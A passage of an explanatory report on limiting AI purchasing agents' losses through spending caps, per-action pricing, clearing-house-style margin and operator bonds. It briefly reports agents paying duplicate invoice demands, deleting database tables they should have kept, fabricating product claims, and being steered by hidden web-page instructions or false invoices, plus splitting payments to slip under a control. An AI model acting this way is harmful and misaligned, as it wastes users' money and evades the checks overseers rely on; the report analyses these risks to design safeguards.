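| Cap | Benefit of an extra dollar | Chance that a fault would exceed the cap | Cost of an extra dollar |
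|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4.0 cents | 70% | 2.4 cents |
| $10,000 | 2.0 cents | 50% | 2.0 cents |
| $20,000 | 1.0 cent | 30% | 1.6 cents |

The best cap is $10,000. If faults were twice as likely, the best cap would fall to about $5,300. Even if the agent never failed, it would be only $20,000, because beyond that point the money would be more useful elsewhere.

Few firms know p or the distribution of L for a new agent, so the result is only as good as their estimates. The result also depends heavily on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands for a repeat payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The researchers recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its model's performance, which in this formula means using a different p for each model. Their evidence comes from very small purchases, and their company, BlockRun, sells access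 to models.

The equation can also have more than one solution, because the cost of an extra dollar falls as the cap rises. Benefits can come in jumps too, as when raising a cap from $3,900 to $4,000 lets the manufacturer's largest routine order through. The firm should therefore compare the total net benefit of several caps instead of relying on the equation alone.

### When a larger cap attracts thieves

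So far p has been constant. But a thief has more reason to attack an agent that can spend $100,000 than one that can spend $100, so p may rise with the cap. The condition then becomes:

B′(x) = p(x) P(L > x) + p′(x) E[min(L, x)] + k

The new middle term is the increase in the number of faults, p′(x), times the average loss from each. Suppose every extra $1,000 of cap raises the monthly chance of a loss by 0.1 percentage points, and the chance is still 2% at a cap of $10,000. If the chance of exceeding the cap changes evenly between the rows of the table, the average loss at that cap is about $7,250. The new term then adds 0.7 cents to the cost of an extra dollar of cap, and the best cap falls from $10,000 to about $7,500.

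This probably still understates the problem, since a thief is likely to take everything the cap allows. The effect is weaker if thieves can't find out how large the cap is.

### What the user can afford to lose

The formula maximises the average result, so it can give a cap high enough for one bad month to ruin the firm. With a constant 2% chance of a fault, a $10,000 cap costs the manufacturer an average of $145 a month in losses. But if the firm has only $6,000 to spare, a single fault could leave it unable to pay its staff. The cap should be the lower of the formula's answer and what the firm can afford to lose, which here is $6,000. If the firm runs several agents, their combined caps should stay within that amount.

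Someone outside the agent's own team should help set its spending budget. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that a ceiling on a customer-service agent's financial authority reflects how much risk the institution will accept. The team responsible for the quality of the agent's conversations should therefore not be the only one to control it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a biometric check before anyone can increase a budget.

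### Pricing each action: the Actuarial Action Interface

A dollar cap treats a refundable $500 purchase and an irreversible one alike. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging them differently. This Chen is an insurance researcher in Taiwan, not one of the benchmark's authors. The proposed Actuarial Action Interface gives an agent a fixed reserve for a task and prices each risky action before the agent can carry it out. The price is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative. If the reserve covers the price, the software deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, the software carries out the safe alternative or asks a person.

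The contract sets the safe alternative in advance for each of seven classes of action.

| Class | Example | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Issuing a small coupon | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Changing an address | Show the change without making it |
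| Destructive | Deleting a database table | Record the proposal |
| High monetary | Issuing a large refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person |

The first three classes of action cost nothing, and a fixed dollar threshold separates low-value monetary actions from high-value ones. Every priced action reduces the reserve, and the software doesn't refund the difference if the actual loss is smaller or zero. The agent receives single-use permissions and never holds the password to the database or payment system. A permission becomes invalid if the situation changes before the agent uses it.

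This caution gives the reserve a statistical guarantee. Suppose the contract allows a 5% chance that losses will exceed the amounts deducted at any point in a task of 20 priced actions. The software can then set each price so that the chance of the action losing more than that is at most 0.25%. Across 20 actions, those chances add up to at most 5%. The guarantee depends on accurate prices, which are hardest to set for rare, large losses.

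Chen measures how much an agent can do with a given reserve and calls the resulting curve the authority frontier. At a low reserve, the agent can do only the free actions. As the reserve grows, the software releases a larger share of the agent's proposed actions, with more weight on the consequential ones. Chen tests this in four settings. One simulates five customer-service cases involving refunds and account changes. Two use 30 recorded agent sessions each, one set from an online shop and the other from an airline. The fourth replays 360 sessions in which agents proposed changes to a database. The table shows the reserve, in the paper's own units, needed to release each share of authority.

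| Setting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Online shop | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

Releasing half the authority took 22 times as much reserve in the database setting as in customer service, largely because deleting a table is hard to undo. The paper's summary gives the database figure as 6,457, but a more detailed passage puts it above 8,000, the largest reserve tested. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the same passage reports that the software had released 55% of authority by 8,000.

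The database results also show that a small increase in a limit can have a large effect. At a reserve of 6,250, the average loss was about $227. Raising the reserve by 4%, to 6,500, made it large enough for agents to delete a table. They did so in 53% of the sessions, and the average loss rose to $947. A firm should therefore check whether even a small increase in an agent's limit would allow a much more dangerous action.

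In customer service, pricing each action led to smaller losses than a simple cap while releasing slightly more authority. The cap released about 75% of authority with an average loss of $287, while the priced system, at a reserve of 700, released 77% with an average loss of $147. This is encouraging, but the results come from five invented cases and a loss model that Chen designed.

The paper also tests three live models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on two database tasks with five runs of each. At a reserve of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was nearly guaranteed because the harmful actions cost far more than 500. At a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted in all five runs a table they should have kept, while DeepSeek did so in two. The model that made further risky proposals most often after a refusal on one task did so least often on the other.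 Chen calls the test a pilot and left out larger models, so it can't show how the strongest agents of late 2026 would behave.

Splitting a payment into smaller ones can defeat this system too. In one test, the software refused a $500 refund because its price of 675 exceeded the reserve of 500. It then allowed ten $50 coupons, each small enough to have a price of zero. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and pricing them together before releasing any. The system still offers no protection if someone steals the credentials behind it.

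For the manufacturer, the seven classes would add little. Any order that binds an outside supplier is an external commitment, whether for $50 of bolts or a $50,000 machine, so only the price would distinguish them. The classes are more useful for an agent that can also issue refunds or change company records, where a dollar cap doesn't cover most of the risk.

### Do tight caps defeat the purpose of an agent?

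The main objection to a tight cap is that it removes the reason for having an agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that simple usage limits can stop an agent halfway through a task, so the user pays for unfinished work. An agent that books a flight but reaches its cap before booking the hotel may be worse than no agent. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes another problem, under-delegation, in which agents are given too little to do. Its example is an expensive engineer doing routine work that an agent could safely handle.

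One reply is that people need to approve only the few actions that matter most. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every decision, and proposes stricter conditions for more serious actions. Under *Provable Authority*, a person can approve one payment above the agent's limit without raising the limit for later payments.

This could work well for the manufacturer. Suppose one of its 20 daily orders is above $1,000, and averages $2,000. If a person approves that order, the agent spends only about $3,000 a day unattended, on the other 19. The rolling cap on unattended spending could then fall from $10,000 to $6,000, a 40% reduction, and still be twice the normal amount. The firm would still need the rolling cap, because a faulty agent could avoid approval by splitting a $4,000 order into four orders of $1,000.

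Requiring a person to approve large transactions works less well when they are frequent or urgent. A trading agent that must act within seconds can't wait for a person, and someone who has to approve 200 payments a day will probably stop reading them. In those cases the user has to choose between a cap that blocks some valuable work and a larger possible loss. For ordinary purchasing, where most orders are small and can wait an hour, a tight cap should block little valuable work.

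## How do clearing houses set margin, and what carries over to agents?

A spending cap limits what an agent can lose, whereas a clearing house will usually let a firm hold a very large position if the firm first posts enough collateral to cover the likely loss if it defaults. Clearing houses have spent decades working out how much collateral to require. Some of their methods suit agents, but others need data or tools that nobody has for an agent.

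### How margin covers a default

A clearing member is a firm that trades directly with a clearing house. If a member buys futures on $10 million of shares and the shares fall 1% on Monday, the member loses $100,000. The clearing house collects that sum in cash, as variation margin, and pays it to the members on the other side. Clearing houses typically collect variation margin at least once a day, according to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a report by international groups of banking, payments and securities regulators.

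Variation margin settles losses that have already happened, but it can't cover losses once a member stops paying. On Tuesday the shares fall another 1.5% and the member misses its payment. The clearing house still owes the money to the other side. It declares a default and takes over the position, but the shares fall a further 1% before it can sell on Wednesday. The loss since the last payment is about $250,000.

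Initial margin is meant to cover that loss. The member posted it in advance, in cash or in safe assets such as government bonds. Margin of $329,000 would cover the whole loss, while margin of $200,000 would leave $50,000 to be covered by further resources, including a default fund to which all members contribute. Because positions and prices change, clearing houses recalculate and collect initial margin at least daily, and many also do so during the day, according to the *Primer on Initial Margin* (2025) from CCP12, the clearing houses' trade association.

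### How much must the margin cover?

The international standard is the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which the regulators' groups now called CPMI and IOSCO published in 2012. It requires initial margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of future exposure, so the margin should be too small in no more than 1% of close-out periods.

The 2012 text still applies. In May 2026, CPMI and IOSCO proposed changes to the guidance and disclosures that accompany it in their *consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin proposals*. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CPMI and IOSCO consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures* that these changes are not meant to add new standards.

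The EU is stricter for some products. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2013) requires margin to cover 99.5% of outcomes over at least five business days for over-the-counter derivatives, which firms agree directly with each other. For other products, the minimum is 99% over two days. The chapter on *Margins* allows one day for some client accounts, but only if the clearing house recalculates their exposure at least every hour and meets several other conditions. Closer monitoring can therefore reduce the collateral a client needs, and the same could be true for agents.

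The chapter also explains that the clearing house must measure the close-out period from its last collection of margin, which may be well before anyone knows there is a problem. The period includes the longest time that could pass between that collection and the declaration of default, plus the time the clearing house needs to plan and carry out the sale.

### The close-out calculation

The simplest estimate of initial margin multiplies four numbers:

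margin = position × daily volatility × z × √days

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the daily percentage change in price, and z is the number of standard deviations the margin must cover. If price changes follow a normal distribution, z is 2.326 for 99% coverage. A $10 million position with 1% daily volatility then needs a margin of $10,000,000 × 0.01 × 2.326 × √2, or about $329,000, for a two-day close-out. For a five-day close-out, √5 replaces √2 and the margin is about $520,000.

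| Coverage | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $329,000 | $520,000 |
| 99.5% | $364,000 | $576,000 |
| 99.7% | $389,000 | $614,000 |

Extending the close-out from two days to five adds 58% to the margin, while raising the coverage from 99% to 99.7% adds only 18%.

Both assumptions in the formula can make the margin too small. Real price changes have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so very large moves happen more often than it predicts. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common fat-tailed alternative. With the same 1% volatility, it raises the one-day loss at the 99% level only from $233,000 to $262,000, but at the 99.9% level it nearly doubles the loss, from $309,000 to $590,000. A firm that checked the normal distribution only against ordinary bad days could easily miss the difference.

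Scaling margin by the square root of time assumes that each day's price change is independent of the last and that volatility stays the same. But prices sometimes keep falling from one day to the next. If the correlation between successive days is 0.3, the two-day margin should be about $375,000 instead of $329,000. Volatility may also jump when a member defaults, since the same turmoil often causes both. If daily volatility rises from 1% to 3%, the $329,000 margin has about a 22% chance of being too small, instead of the intended 1%.

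### From fixed scenarios to simulated losses

Clearing houses therefore use more elaborate methods, the best known of which is SPAN, which the Chicago exchange company CME developed in 1988. More than 50 exchanges and clearing organisations use it, according to CME Group's *SPAN methodology*. SPAN calculates what a portfolio would lose in a fixed set of scenarios, 16 in the standard version. In 14 of them, the price stays the same or moves up or down by a third, two thirds or all of a set range, with volatility either rising or falling. The other two are extreme price moves, for which SPAN counts only about a third of the loss. The worst result is the basis for the margin.

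Scenarios are particularly useful for options. A firm that has sold options may lose nothing on a small price move and a great deal on a large one, so multiplying its position by a single volatility figure would be misleading. SPAN also sets a minimum charge for sold options, and CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* explains that the larger of this minimum and the scenario result applies. The minimum protects the clearing house against options that look harmless in every scenario.

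Historical simulation uses real price changes instead of invented scenarios. The clearing house takes the price changes from each past day, or period of several days, and calculates what today's portfolio would lose if they happened again. It then ranks the losses. With 1,000 past periods, the margin for 99% coverage is roughly the tenth-largest loss. The method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of price changes, but it includes only changes that are in the data.

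It also leaves very few observations of extreme losses, which matter most for setting margin. LCH, a large clearing house in London, sets margin at a 99.7% level, and for shares it uses at least four years of data, or about 1,000 trading days. Only about three of those days lie beyond the 99.7% point. The table, drawn from LCH's *Risk Management*, shows the minimum data and close-out periods for several of its services.

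| Service | What members trade | Minimum data | Close-out period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwapClear | Interest rate swaps | 10 years | 5 days, or 7 for client accounts |
| ForexClear | Currency derivatives | 10 years | 5 days, or 7 for client accounts |
| RepoClear | Short-term loans secured on bonds | 10 years | 5 days |
| Listed Rates | Exchange-traded interest rate contracts | 10 years | 2 days |
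| EquityClear | Shares | 4 years | 3 days |

Every service in the table except EquityClear uses filtered historical simulation, which rescales past price changes to current volatility. Suppose a price fell 3% on a day when volatility was 2%, a fall of 1.5 times volatility. The method treats that day as a 1.5% fall if volatility is now 1%, or a 6% fall if it is now 4%. This keeps old data relevant, but it makes the margin depend on the clearing house's estimates of volatility for today and for every past day.

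Many clearing houses measure the tail by expected shortfall instead of value at risk. In the fat-tailed example above, the one-day 99% value at risk is $262,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% of days is $404,000. Under the normal distribution the two figures are much closer, at $233,000 and $267,000. LCH uses expected shortfall for interest rate and currency derivatives. LCH's *Ltd Risk Management* describes the model as simulating portfolio values from ten years of market data.

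OCC, which clears exchange-traded options in the United States, fits statistical models to the prices and volatilities that affect its members' portfolios, allowing for fat tails and for prices that fall together in a crisis. It then draws a large number of random scenarios from these models. According to OCC's *Margin Methodology*, the base margin is the 99% expected shortfall over two days. OCC then recalculates the shortfall as if shares moved in perfect step, and again as if they moved independently, and adds part of any increase. It tests both cases because a firm that relies on diversification can lose more than the historical pattern implies when shares move together, and so can a firm that has hedged one share with another when they move independently. OCC also increases the margin to allow for sampling error.

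Each method needs different data.

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Close-out formula | Position, volatility and close-out period |
| Fixed scenarios (SPAN) | Positions, a range of price and volatility moves for each product, and a formula for pricing options |
| Historical simulation | Positions and several years of daily prices, including periods of stress |
| Filtered historical simulation | The same, plus an estimate of volatility for today and each past day |
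| Random simulation (OCC) | Enough price history to fit a model of each risk and of how the risks move together |

Only the scenario method can work with almost no history, because someone can choose the ranges by judgment. CME's newer system still leaves room for judgment. CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality* describes the margin as a weighted average of a historical loss and a stress loss, plus charges for liquidity and concentration. The historical loss is based on at least ten years of data, and the stress loss can include events that have never happened.

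### A sudden default in the credit market

LCH's affiliate LCH SA clears credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. The seller of this protection can lose money gradually, as the price of protection rises, or suddenly, if the borrower defaults and the seller owes a large sum. The sudden loss is the closest thing in clearing to a serious agent failure.

On May 26, 2026, the SEC approved changes to how LCH SA sets margin for these contracts. For gradual price changes, LCH SA calculates the expected shortfall over five days from rescaled historical data and a value at risk from the original data, then charges the larger of the two (*Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the CDSClear Risk Framework*, 2026).

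LCH SA only partly adjusts old data to current volatility. Its new rules give a 25% weight to today's volatility and 75% to volatility on the day the data comes from, where each previously had 50%. If the price fell 3% on a day when volatility was 2%, and volatility is now 4%, full rescaling would turn the fall into 6%. The old weights would turn it into 4.5%, and the new weights turn it into 3.75%. The new weights therefore make margin less sensitive to a sudden burst of volatility.

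LCH SA also changed the historical period it uses. It had used all data since 2007, so each quiet year made the financial crisis a smaller part of the sample. It now uses the latest ten years and adds July 2007 to June 2010 as a separate stress period. Every year it will test how much the margin would change if the oldest of the ten years dropped out.

None of this would capture a sudden default, so LCH SA adds a separate charge for it. The calculation assumes that particular borrowers default and that lenders get back a set share of the debt, called the recovery rate. If a member has sold protection on $10 million of debt and the assumed recovery rate is 40%, the default would cost the member $6 million. An estimate based on a price history in which that borrower never defaulted could be far smaller.

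### Charges for positions that are hard to sell

The basic methods assume that the clearing house can sell a position within the close-out period at about the market price. Add-ons cover cases where it can't. CME's liquidity charge reflects the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. If selling the $10 million position costs 0.2% of its value, the charge would be $20,000.

A concentration charge covers positions that are large for their market. Suppose the $10 million position is in a product that trades only $5 million a day, and the clearing house can sell a fifth of that volume without driving the price down. At $1 million a day, it needs ten days to sell the position. The risk shrinks as it sells, but under the same assumptions as before, it still needs about $456,000 in margin at 99%, which is $127,000 more than for the two-day sale. CME applies its charge when a position exceeds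 a threshold based on recent average daily volume.

LCH also requires extra margin from members with weaker credit and for positions with wrong-way risk. This is the risk that a position loses most when the member is least able to pay, as when a bank has sold protection against its own government's default.

A clearing house can require less margin when one position offsets another. If two positions need $300,000 and $200,000 of margin separately but only $100,000 together, combining them would save $400,000. The EU regulation generally lets the clearing house pass on at most 80% of that saving, so the member must post at least $180,000. The clearing house must also show that the relationship between the prices is reliable and has an economic basis.

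### Translating the inputs for an agent

Each part of this calculation has a rough counterpart for an agent. The last column applies these counterparts to the small manufacturer, whose agent may commit at most $10,000 in any 24 hours. The 15% fee is invented.

| Clearing house | Agent | The manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Unspent authority plus commitments that nobody has checked | Up to $10,000 |
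| Price volatility | How often serious faults occur and how much each costs | A fault in 2% of months |
| Close-out period | Time from the last successful check until the agent stops | Up to 3 hours |
| Variation margin | Regular checks of past orders, with any losses settled at once | A daily review |
| Liquidity charge | Cost of cancelling, returning or reselling a purchase | A 15% return fee |
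| Concentration charge | Extra collateral for a single large or irreversible commitment | A 12-month contract |

The agent's position includes its unchecked orders as well as what it can still spend. If the agent has placed $4,000 of orders by noon and nobody has checked them, they may all be wrong. It could still place another $6,000, so the exposure is $10,000. If staff check the morning's orders and find them correct, the exposure falls to $6,000 until those orders drop out of the 24-hour window and the agent can spend more. A regular check therefore serves part of the purpose of variation margin, because it leaves only the latest purchases unchecked.

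The EU's rule for adding up the close-out period carries over well to agents. The manufacturer's 3 hours might consist of two and a half hours until somebody next checks the orders and half an hour to confirm the problem and cancel the agent's access. If staff checked every hour, the total would be an hour and a half. The agent could then place 15 orders instead of 30 before it was stopped, and the worst case without a rolling cap would fall from $120,000 to $60,000.

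The square-root rule does not carry over to agents. Prices rise on some days and fall on others, so the moves partly cancel and risk grows more slowly than time. A faulty agent's wrong purchases add up. At 10 orders an hour and $250 an order, it commits $7,500 in 3 hours and $30,000 in 12. The square-root rule would multiply the 3-hour figure by two, the square root of four, and give only $15,000. The size of the position is also known when a clearing house takes it over from a defaulting member, and the uncertainty is about its price, whereas a faulty agent keeps buying until somebody stops it.

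Volatility is the hardest input to translate because it has to be replaced by two numbers, the frequency of faults and their severity. The earlier best-cap example assumed that an uncapped fault would cost more than $5,000 in 70% of cases, more than $10,000 in 50% and more than $20,000 in 30%. If there is at most one fault a month, these figures give the following value at risk for an agent with no cap.

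| Chance of a fault in a month | 99% value at risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0 |
| 1.4% | About $5,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 |
| 3.3% | About $20,000 |

At 2%, for example, the chance of losing more than $10,000 is 2% × 50%, or 1%. As with agent C earlier, a small error in the estimated chance can make the result zero. The close-out formula is less sensitive to such errors, because a volatility estimate that is half the true value still gives half the correct margin.

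### Agent failures are rare

A clearing house gets a new price for most products every day, or about 2,500 in ten years. Each price helps it estimate volatility, even when no member defaults. The user of an agent learns much less about the size of a serious failure from the agent's correct orders. If the manufacturer's agent has a serious fault in 2% of months, the firm would see between two and three in ten years on average, and few operators would keep the same model for that long.

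Clearing houses accept products with no history, but the EU regulation requires them to start from conservative assumptions and adapt the margin promptly as prices come in. For a new futures contract, a few months of trading provide useful evidence about ordinary price moves. An agent's user would learn little about the risk of a serious fault from a few months without one, so the conservative assumptions would have to stay in place much longer.

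LCH SA's charge for sudden defaults is a better model. It assumes that the borrower defaults and calculates the loss, so it doesn't need a past default by that borrower. The manufacturer could likewise assume that its agent fails and estimate how much the agent could spend before someone stopped it. This method doesn't give the exact probability of a failure, but it avoids an estimate of zero when the agent hasn't failed yet.

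Clearing houses also have some experience with binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. In May 2026 the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by The Options Clearing Corporation* (2026) approved changes to OCC's method so that it could clear them. The loss on such an option resembles the loss from an agent that either works or wastes its whole budget. But a binary option usually depends on something that people can follow until the option expires, such as a share price, and there is no similar signal that an agent is approaching a fault.

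### Nobody can hedge a mistaken payment

The clearing house in the first example can reduce its risk before it finds a buyer for the defaulter's position. It can sell futures on the same shares, so that gains on the futures offset further losses on the position, and then auction the position to other members. A margin of $329,000 can protect a $10 million position, of which it is only 3.3%, because it needs to cover price changes only for the few days before another member takes over the position.

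A mistaken payment may lose its full value. If the manufacturer's agent sends $10,000 in digital currency to a thief, no trade can offset the loss, and nobody will buy the firm's claim for close to $10,000. Collateral of 3.3% would cover only $330. An agent that can make irreversible payments may therefore need collateral close to the whole amount it can spend.

Ordinary purchases fall in between. If a supplier takes back unwanted parts for a 15% fee, a $4,000 mistake costs $600, plus staff time. If the firm has to resell custom-cut steel at 60% of the price, the same mistake costs $1,600. The firm can use these figures to lower its loss estimate, as long as the supplier has agreed to the terms in advance.

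Different agents' exposures seldom offset each other. A futures portfolio may contain one position that gains when another loses, but one agent's unnecessary steel order doesn't cancel another's order for the wrong machine. The manufacturer should normally add the agents' exposures together. The EU's 80% rule would have little effect because there would be few offsets to apply it to.

### When has an agent defaulted?

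A clearing house knows that a member has failed to pay because the money hasn't arrived, and it can calculate the loss on the member's position from market prices. An agent's failure is harder to recognise. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for clearing agents' transactions, distinguishes the two kinds of failure: "Performance failure is not counterparty failure." Wagman's example of the family holiday is a performance failure.

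Under the proposal, the user and the agent's operator first sign a record of what the agent must do and what evidence will prove it was done. After the work, several independent checks, which may include human reviewers, compare the evidence with this record. The system then decides who was at fault and whether to release, refund or forfeit money. A payment remains provisional until the evidence is good enough, any conflict between the checks is resolved and the time for appeal has passed. The system can pause a task to recalculate margin if the exposure changes.

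The provisional period would be valuable even without the rest of the system. If the manufacturer's payments became final only after 24 hours and staff checked orders within 3 hours, the firm could cancel most mistakes before the payments became final. The burden would fall largely on suppliers, who would have to wait for their money or ship goods before they could be sure of keeping it. Few suppliers would accept that for a $50 box of bolts. The approach is more promising for a $40,000 machine part, where avoiding a serious dispute is worth a day's delay.

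Such checks can't supply a true equivalent of variation margin, because reviewers may disagree about whether an agent's choice of hotel or supplier was wrong at all. Until they agree, nobody can say how much collateral the choice should use up. Clearing houses don't have this problem with a futures contract, since they can all see the same market price and will agree almost exactly on the daily loss.

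### An attacker can choose the worst case

Margin methods treat price changes as events that no one causes deliberately. People do manipulate markets, but moving the price of a heavily traded product takes a great deal of money. An attacker may be able to steer an agent with only a false invoice or an instruction hidden on a web page, and can wait until the agent has its largest budget and the staff have gone home.

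Past data can then be badly misleading. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has bought from honest suppliers for a year and has never paid an invoice twice. If a dishonest supplier discovers that the agent will pay an invoice again when asked, as models often did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, losses may go from zero to the full cap in an afternoon, with no warning in the year's records.

Wrong-way risk is the closest idea in clearing to the risk of an attacker controlling an agent, since both involve losses that are largest when protection is weakest. A clearing house handles wrong-way risk by adding a charge to a margin it can otherwise estimate from prices. But when an attacker controls the agent, the likely loss is all the money the agent can spend. Covering 99.7% of outcomes instead of 99% makes no difference if nearly every successful attack takes the same amount.

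### Scenarios for the purchasing agent

Fixed scenarios suit an agent better than simulation methods because they require judgment about what could go wrong rather than a long record of failures. The manufacturer could begin with four scenarios, using its caps of $4,000 per order and $10,000 in any 24 hours. The recovery figures are invented.

| Scenario | Amount committed | What the firm recovers | Loss |
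|---|---|---|---|
| The agent places an average order 30 times | $7,500 | Suppliers take the goods back for a 15% fee | $1,125 |
| The agent twice orders $4,000 of the wrong steel | $8,000 | The firm resells it at 60% of the price | $3,200 |
| The agent signs a 12-month contract at $300 a month | $3,600 | Nothing | $3,600 |
| A thief takes control of the agent | $10,000 | Nothing | $10,000 |

Following SPAN, the firm would take the worst result, $10,000. SPAN discounts its most extreme price moves because they are unlikely, but the firm shouldn't discount theft this way, since a thief chooses when to steal and how much to take.

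If theft is on the list, the worst loss equals the spending cap. The firm could lower that loss by making theft much harder, for example by letting the agent pay only established suppliers and ship goods only to the firm's own warehouse. If that worked, the worst remaining loss would be $3,600, a little over a third of the cap. A clearing house has no comparable way to make prices less volatile.

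## How much collateral should stand behind an agent, and who should post it?

Collateral can compensate a user after a loss, and it can deter misconduct by costing the wrongdoer money. The amount needed for compensation depends on how much the user could lose, while the amount needed for deterrence depends on how much someone could gain by cheating and how likely the user is to find out.

The bond needed to deter an operator from cheating can be much smaller or larger than the bond needed to compensate the user. Suppose an operator saves $5 on a job by secretly switching its agent to a cheaper model, and that model orders $10,000 of the wrong steel. If the user has a 50% chance of discovering the switch, a $10 bond cancels the operator's expected gain, but compensating the user could require the full $10,000. With a secret commission, deterrence can require the larger bond. If a supplier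 pays the operator $2,000 to steer orders its way, overcharges the user by $500, and the arrangement has a 90% chance of going undetected, compensating the user requires $500 and deterring the operator requires $20,000.

One bond can serve both purposes, so the operator should post the larger of the two amounts rather than their sum.

### The smallest bond that deters

Let G be the operator's gain from misconduct, q the chance that the user catches it, and B the bond it then forfeits. If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, its average profit from cheating is G − qB. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

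B ≥ G / q

If the user recovers the gain whenever it catches the operator, the operator keeps G only with probability 1 − q. Its average profit is (1 − q)G − qB, and a smaller bond is enough:

B ≥ G(1 − q) / q

The table shows both bonds for a gain of $10,000.

| Chance of catching misconduct | Bond if the operator keeps the gain | Bond if the user recovers the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
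| 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $12,500 | $2,500 |

The formulas assume that the operator has nothing else to lose. Prosecution, lawsuits and lost customers also deter operators, although one that can easily reappear under a new name has less to fear from a ruined reputation.

The idea is much older than AI agents. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered requiring law enforcers to post bonds to control bribery. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derived the first formula for workers who might shirk or steal, and noted that it implied an employer could spend almost nothing on catching thieves if it demanded enormous bonds. At a 1% chance of detection, a $1 million bond would deter a $10,000 theft. In practice, employers watch their staff closely and rarely ask for bonds.

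Workers' lack of cash can't fully explain why employers rarely require them to post bonds, because employers could still take whatever workers have. Another possible reason is that an employer holding a large bond is tempted to accuse an honest worker in order to keep it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't remove the temptation, since the employer can still threaten forfeiture to make the worker accept lower pay. Dickens and colleagues think the most plausible explanations are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale.

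Morale matters less for a contract between two firms, but the legal limits still apply. A US court may refuse to enforce a clause that makes an operator forfeit $20,000 for a $10,000 loss, since the extra $10,000 looks like a penalty. The user may do better by spending money to check the agent's work. If checking raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, and the user can recover the gain, the necessary bond falls from $10,000 to $2,500.

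### How often would a user catch misconduct?

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that offers a rough measure of q. The operator promises that its agent will follow certain rules, such as paying only approved merchants, and deposits a reserve behind each promise. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so the operator can't rewrite it unnoticed. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small deposit, and an independent verifier checks the record against the rule. If the operator fails to produce a matching record within three days, the user wins.

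On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the agent's software also recorded the user's permissions in a structured form. For a $10,000 gain that the operator keeps, these rates imply bonds of about $15,700 and $12,500, respectively.

Those bonds are probably too small to deter deliberate misconduct. A cheating operator would favour violations that the record doesn't show, and the system handles only rules that a program can check. Users also have to suspect something before they file a claim. If they challenge only half of the bad runs, the lower detection rate falls to 31.8% and the required bond rises to about $31,400.

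Large bonds also cost honest operators money, because the system wrongly found violations at a rate of about 7%. If an operator lost a $15,700 bond for every wrong finding, a challenge to an honest run would cost it about $1,050 on average. Users who lose a challenge forfeit their deposit to the operator, which should discourage speculative claims.

The payout also gives a malicious user a reason to trick the agent into breaking a rule. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that the agent should follow its rules anyway. A simple safeguard is to pay the user no more than the actual loss and send the rest of the forfeited bond elsewhere, such as to a fund that covers other users.

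### A bond disciplines whoever loses it

An AI model doesn't own the collateral behind it, and little evidence shows that the threat of a penalty reliably changes what models do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested AI merchants that could invent claims about their products. A penalty alone barely changed how often they did so, and fabrication fell sharply only when the penalty also triggered a specially written reflection for the model to read. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which people cooperate more when they can punish each other, and found that the option to punish did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested.

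In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed by choosing content to post. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after losing a post to a removal penalty, compared with 34.5% after a round without a penalty. These results show no sign of deterrence, but they don't prove that penalties caused the higher rate, because the agents most inclined to post harmful content also lose the most posts.

However, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models did respond to contracts and to whether others could observe them. Still, a user shouldn't rely on a model acting more carefully because somebody else's money is at risk.

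The operator is a good candidate to post the collateral because it can respond to a bond by choosing a better model, testing it, restricting its tools and stopping it sooner. The operator also usually signs the contract with the user. *The Agent Economy* (2026) likewise recommends relying at first on the liability of an agent's human creator or operator, then moving gradually towards insurance and stakes posted by agents.

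When the fault lies in the model, the model provider is the better party to hold responsible, because only the provider can fix it. But the provider rarely knows what the user asked for or how much the agent may spend. A workable compromise is for the operator to compensate the user and then claim against the provider. Under current contracts, however, the operator could recover little. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms normally cap liability at twelve months of fees, much like the consumer terms described earlier.

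If a firm runs its own agent, as Mercury's customers do, a bond would only repay the firm with its own money. The firm instead needs savings, insurance or a smaller budget for the agent.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

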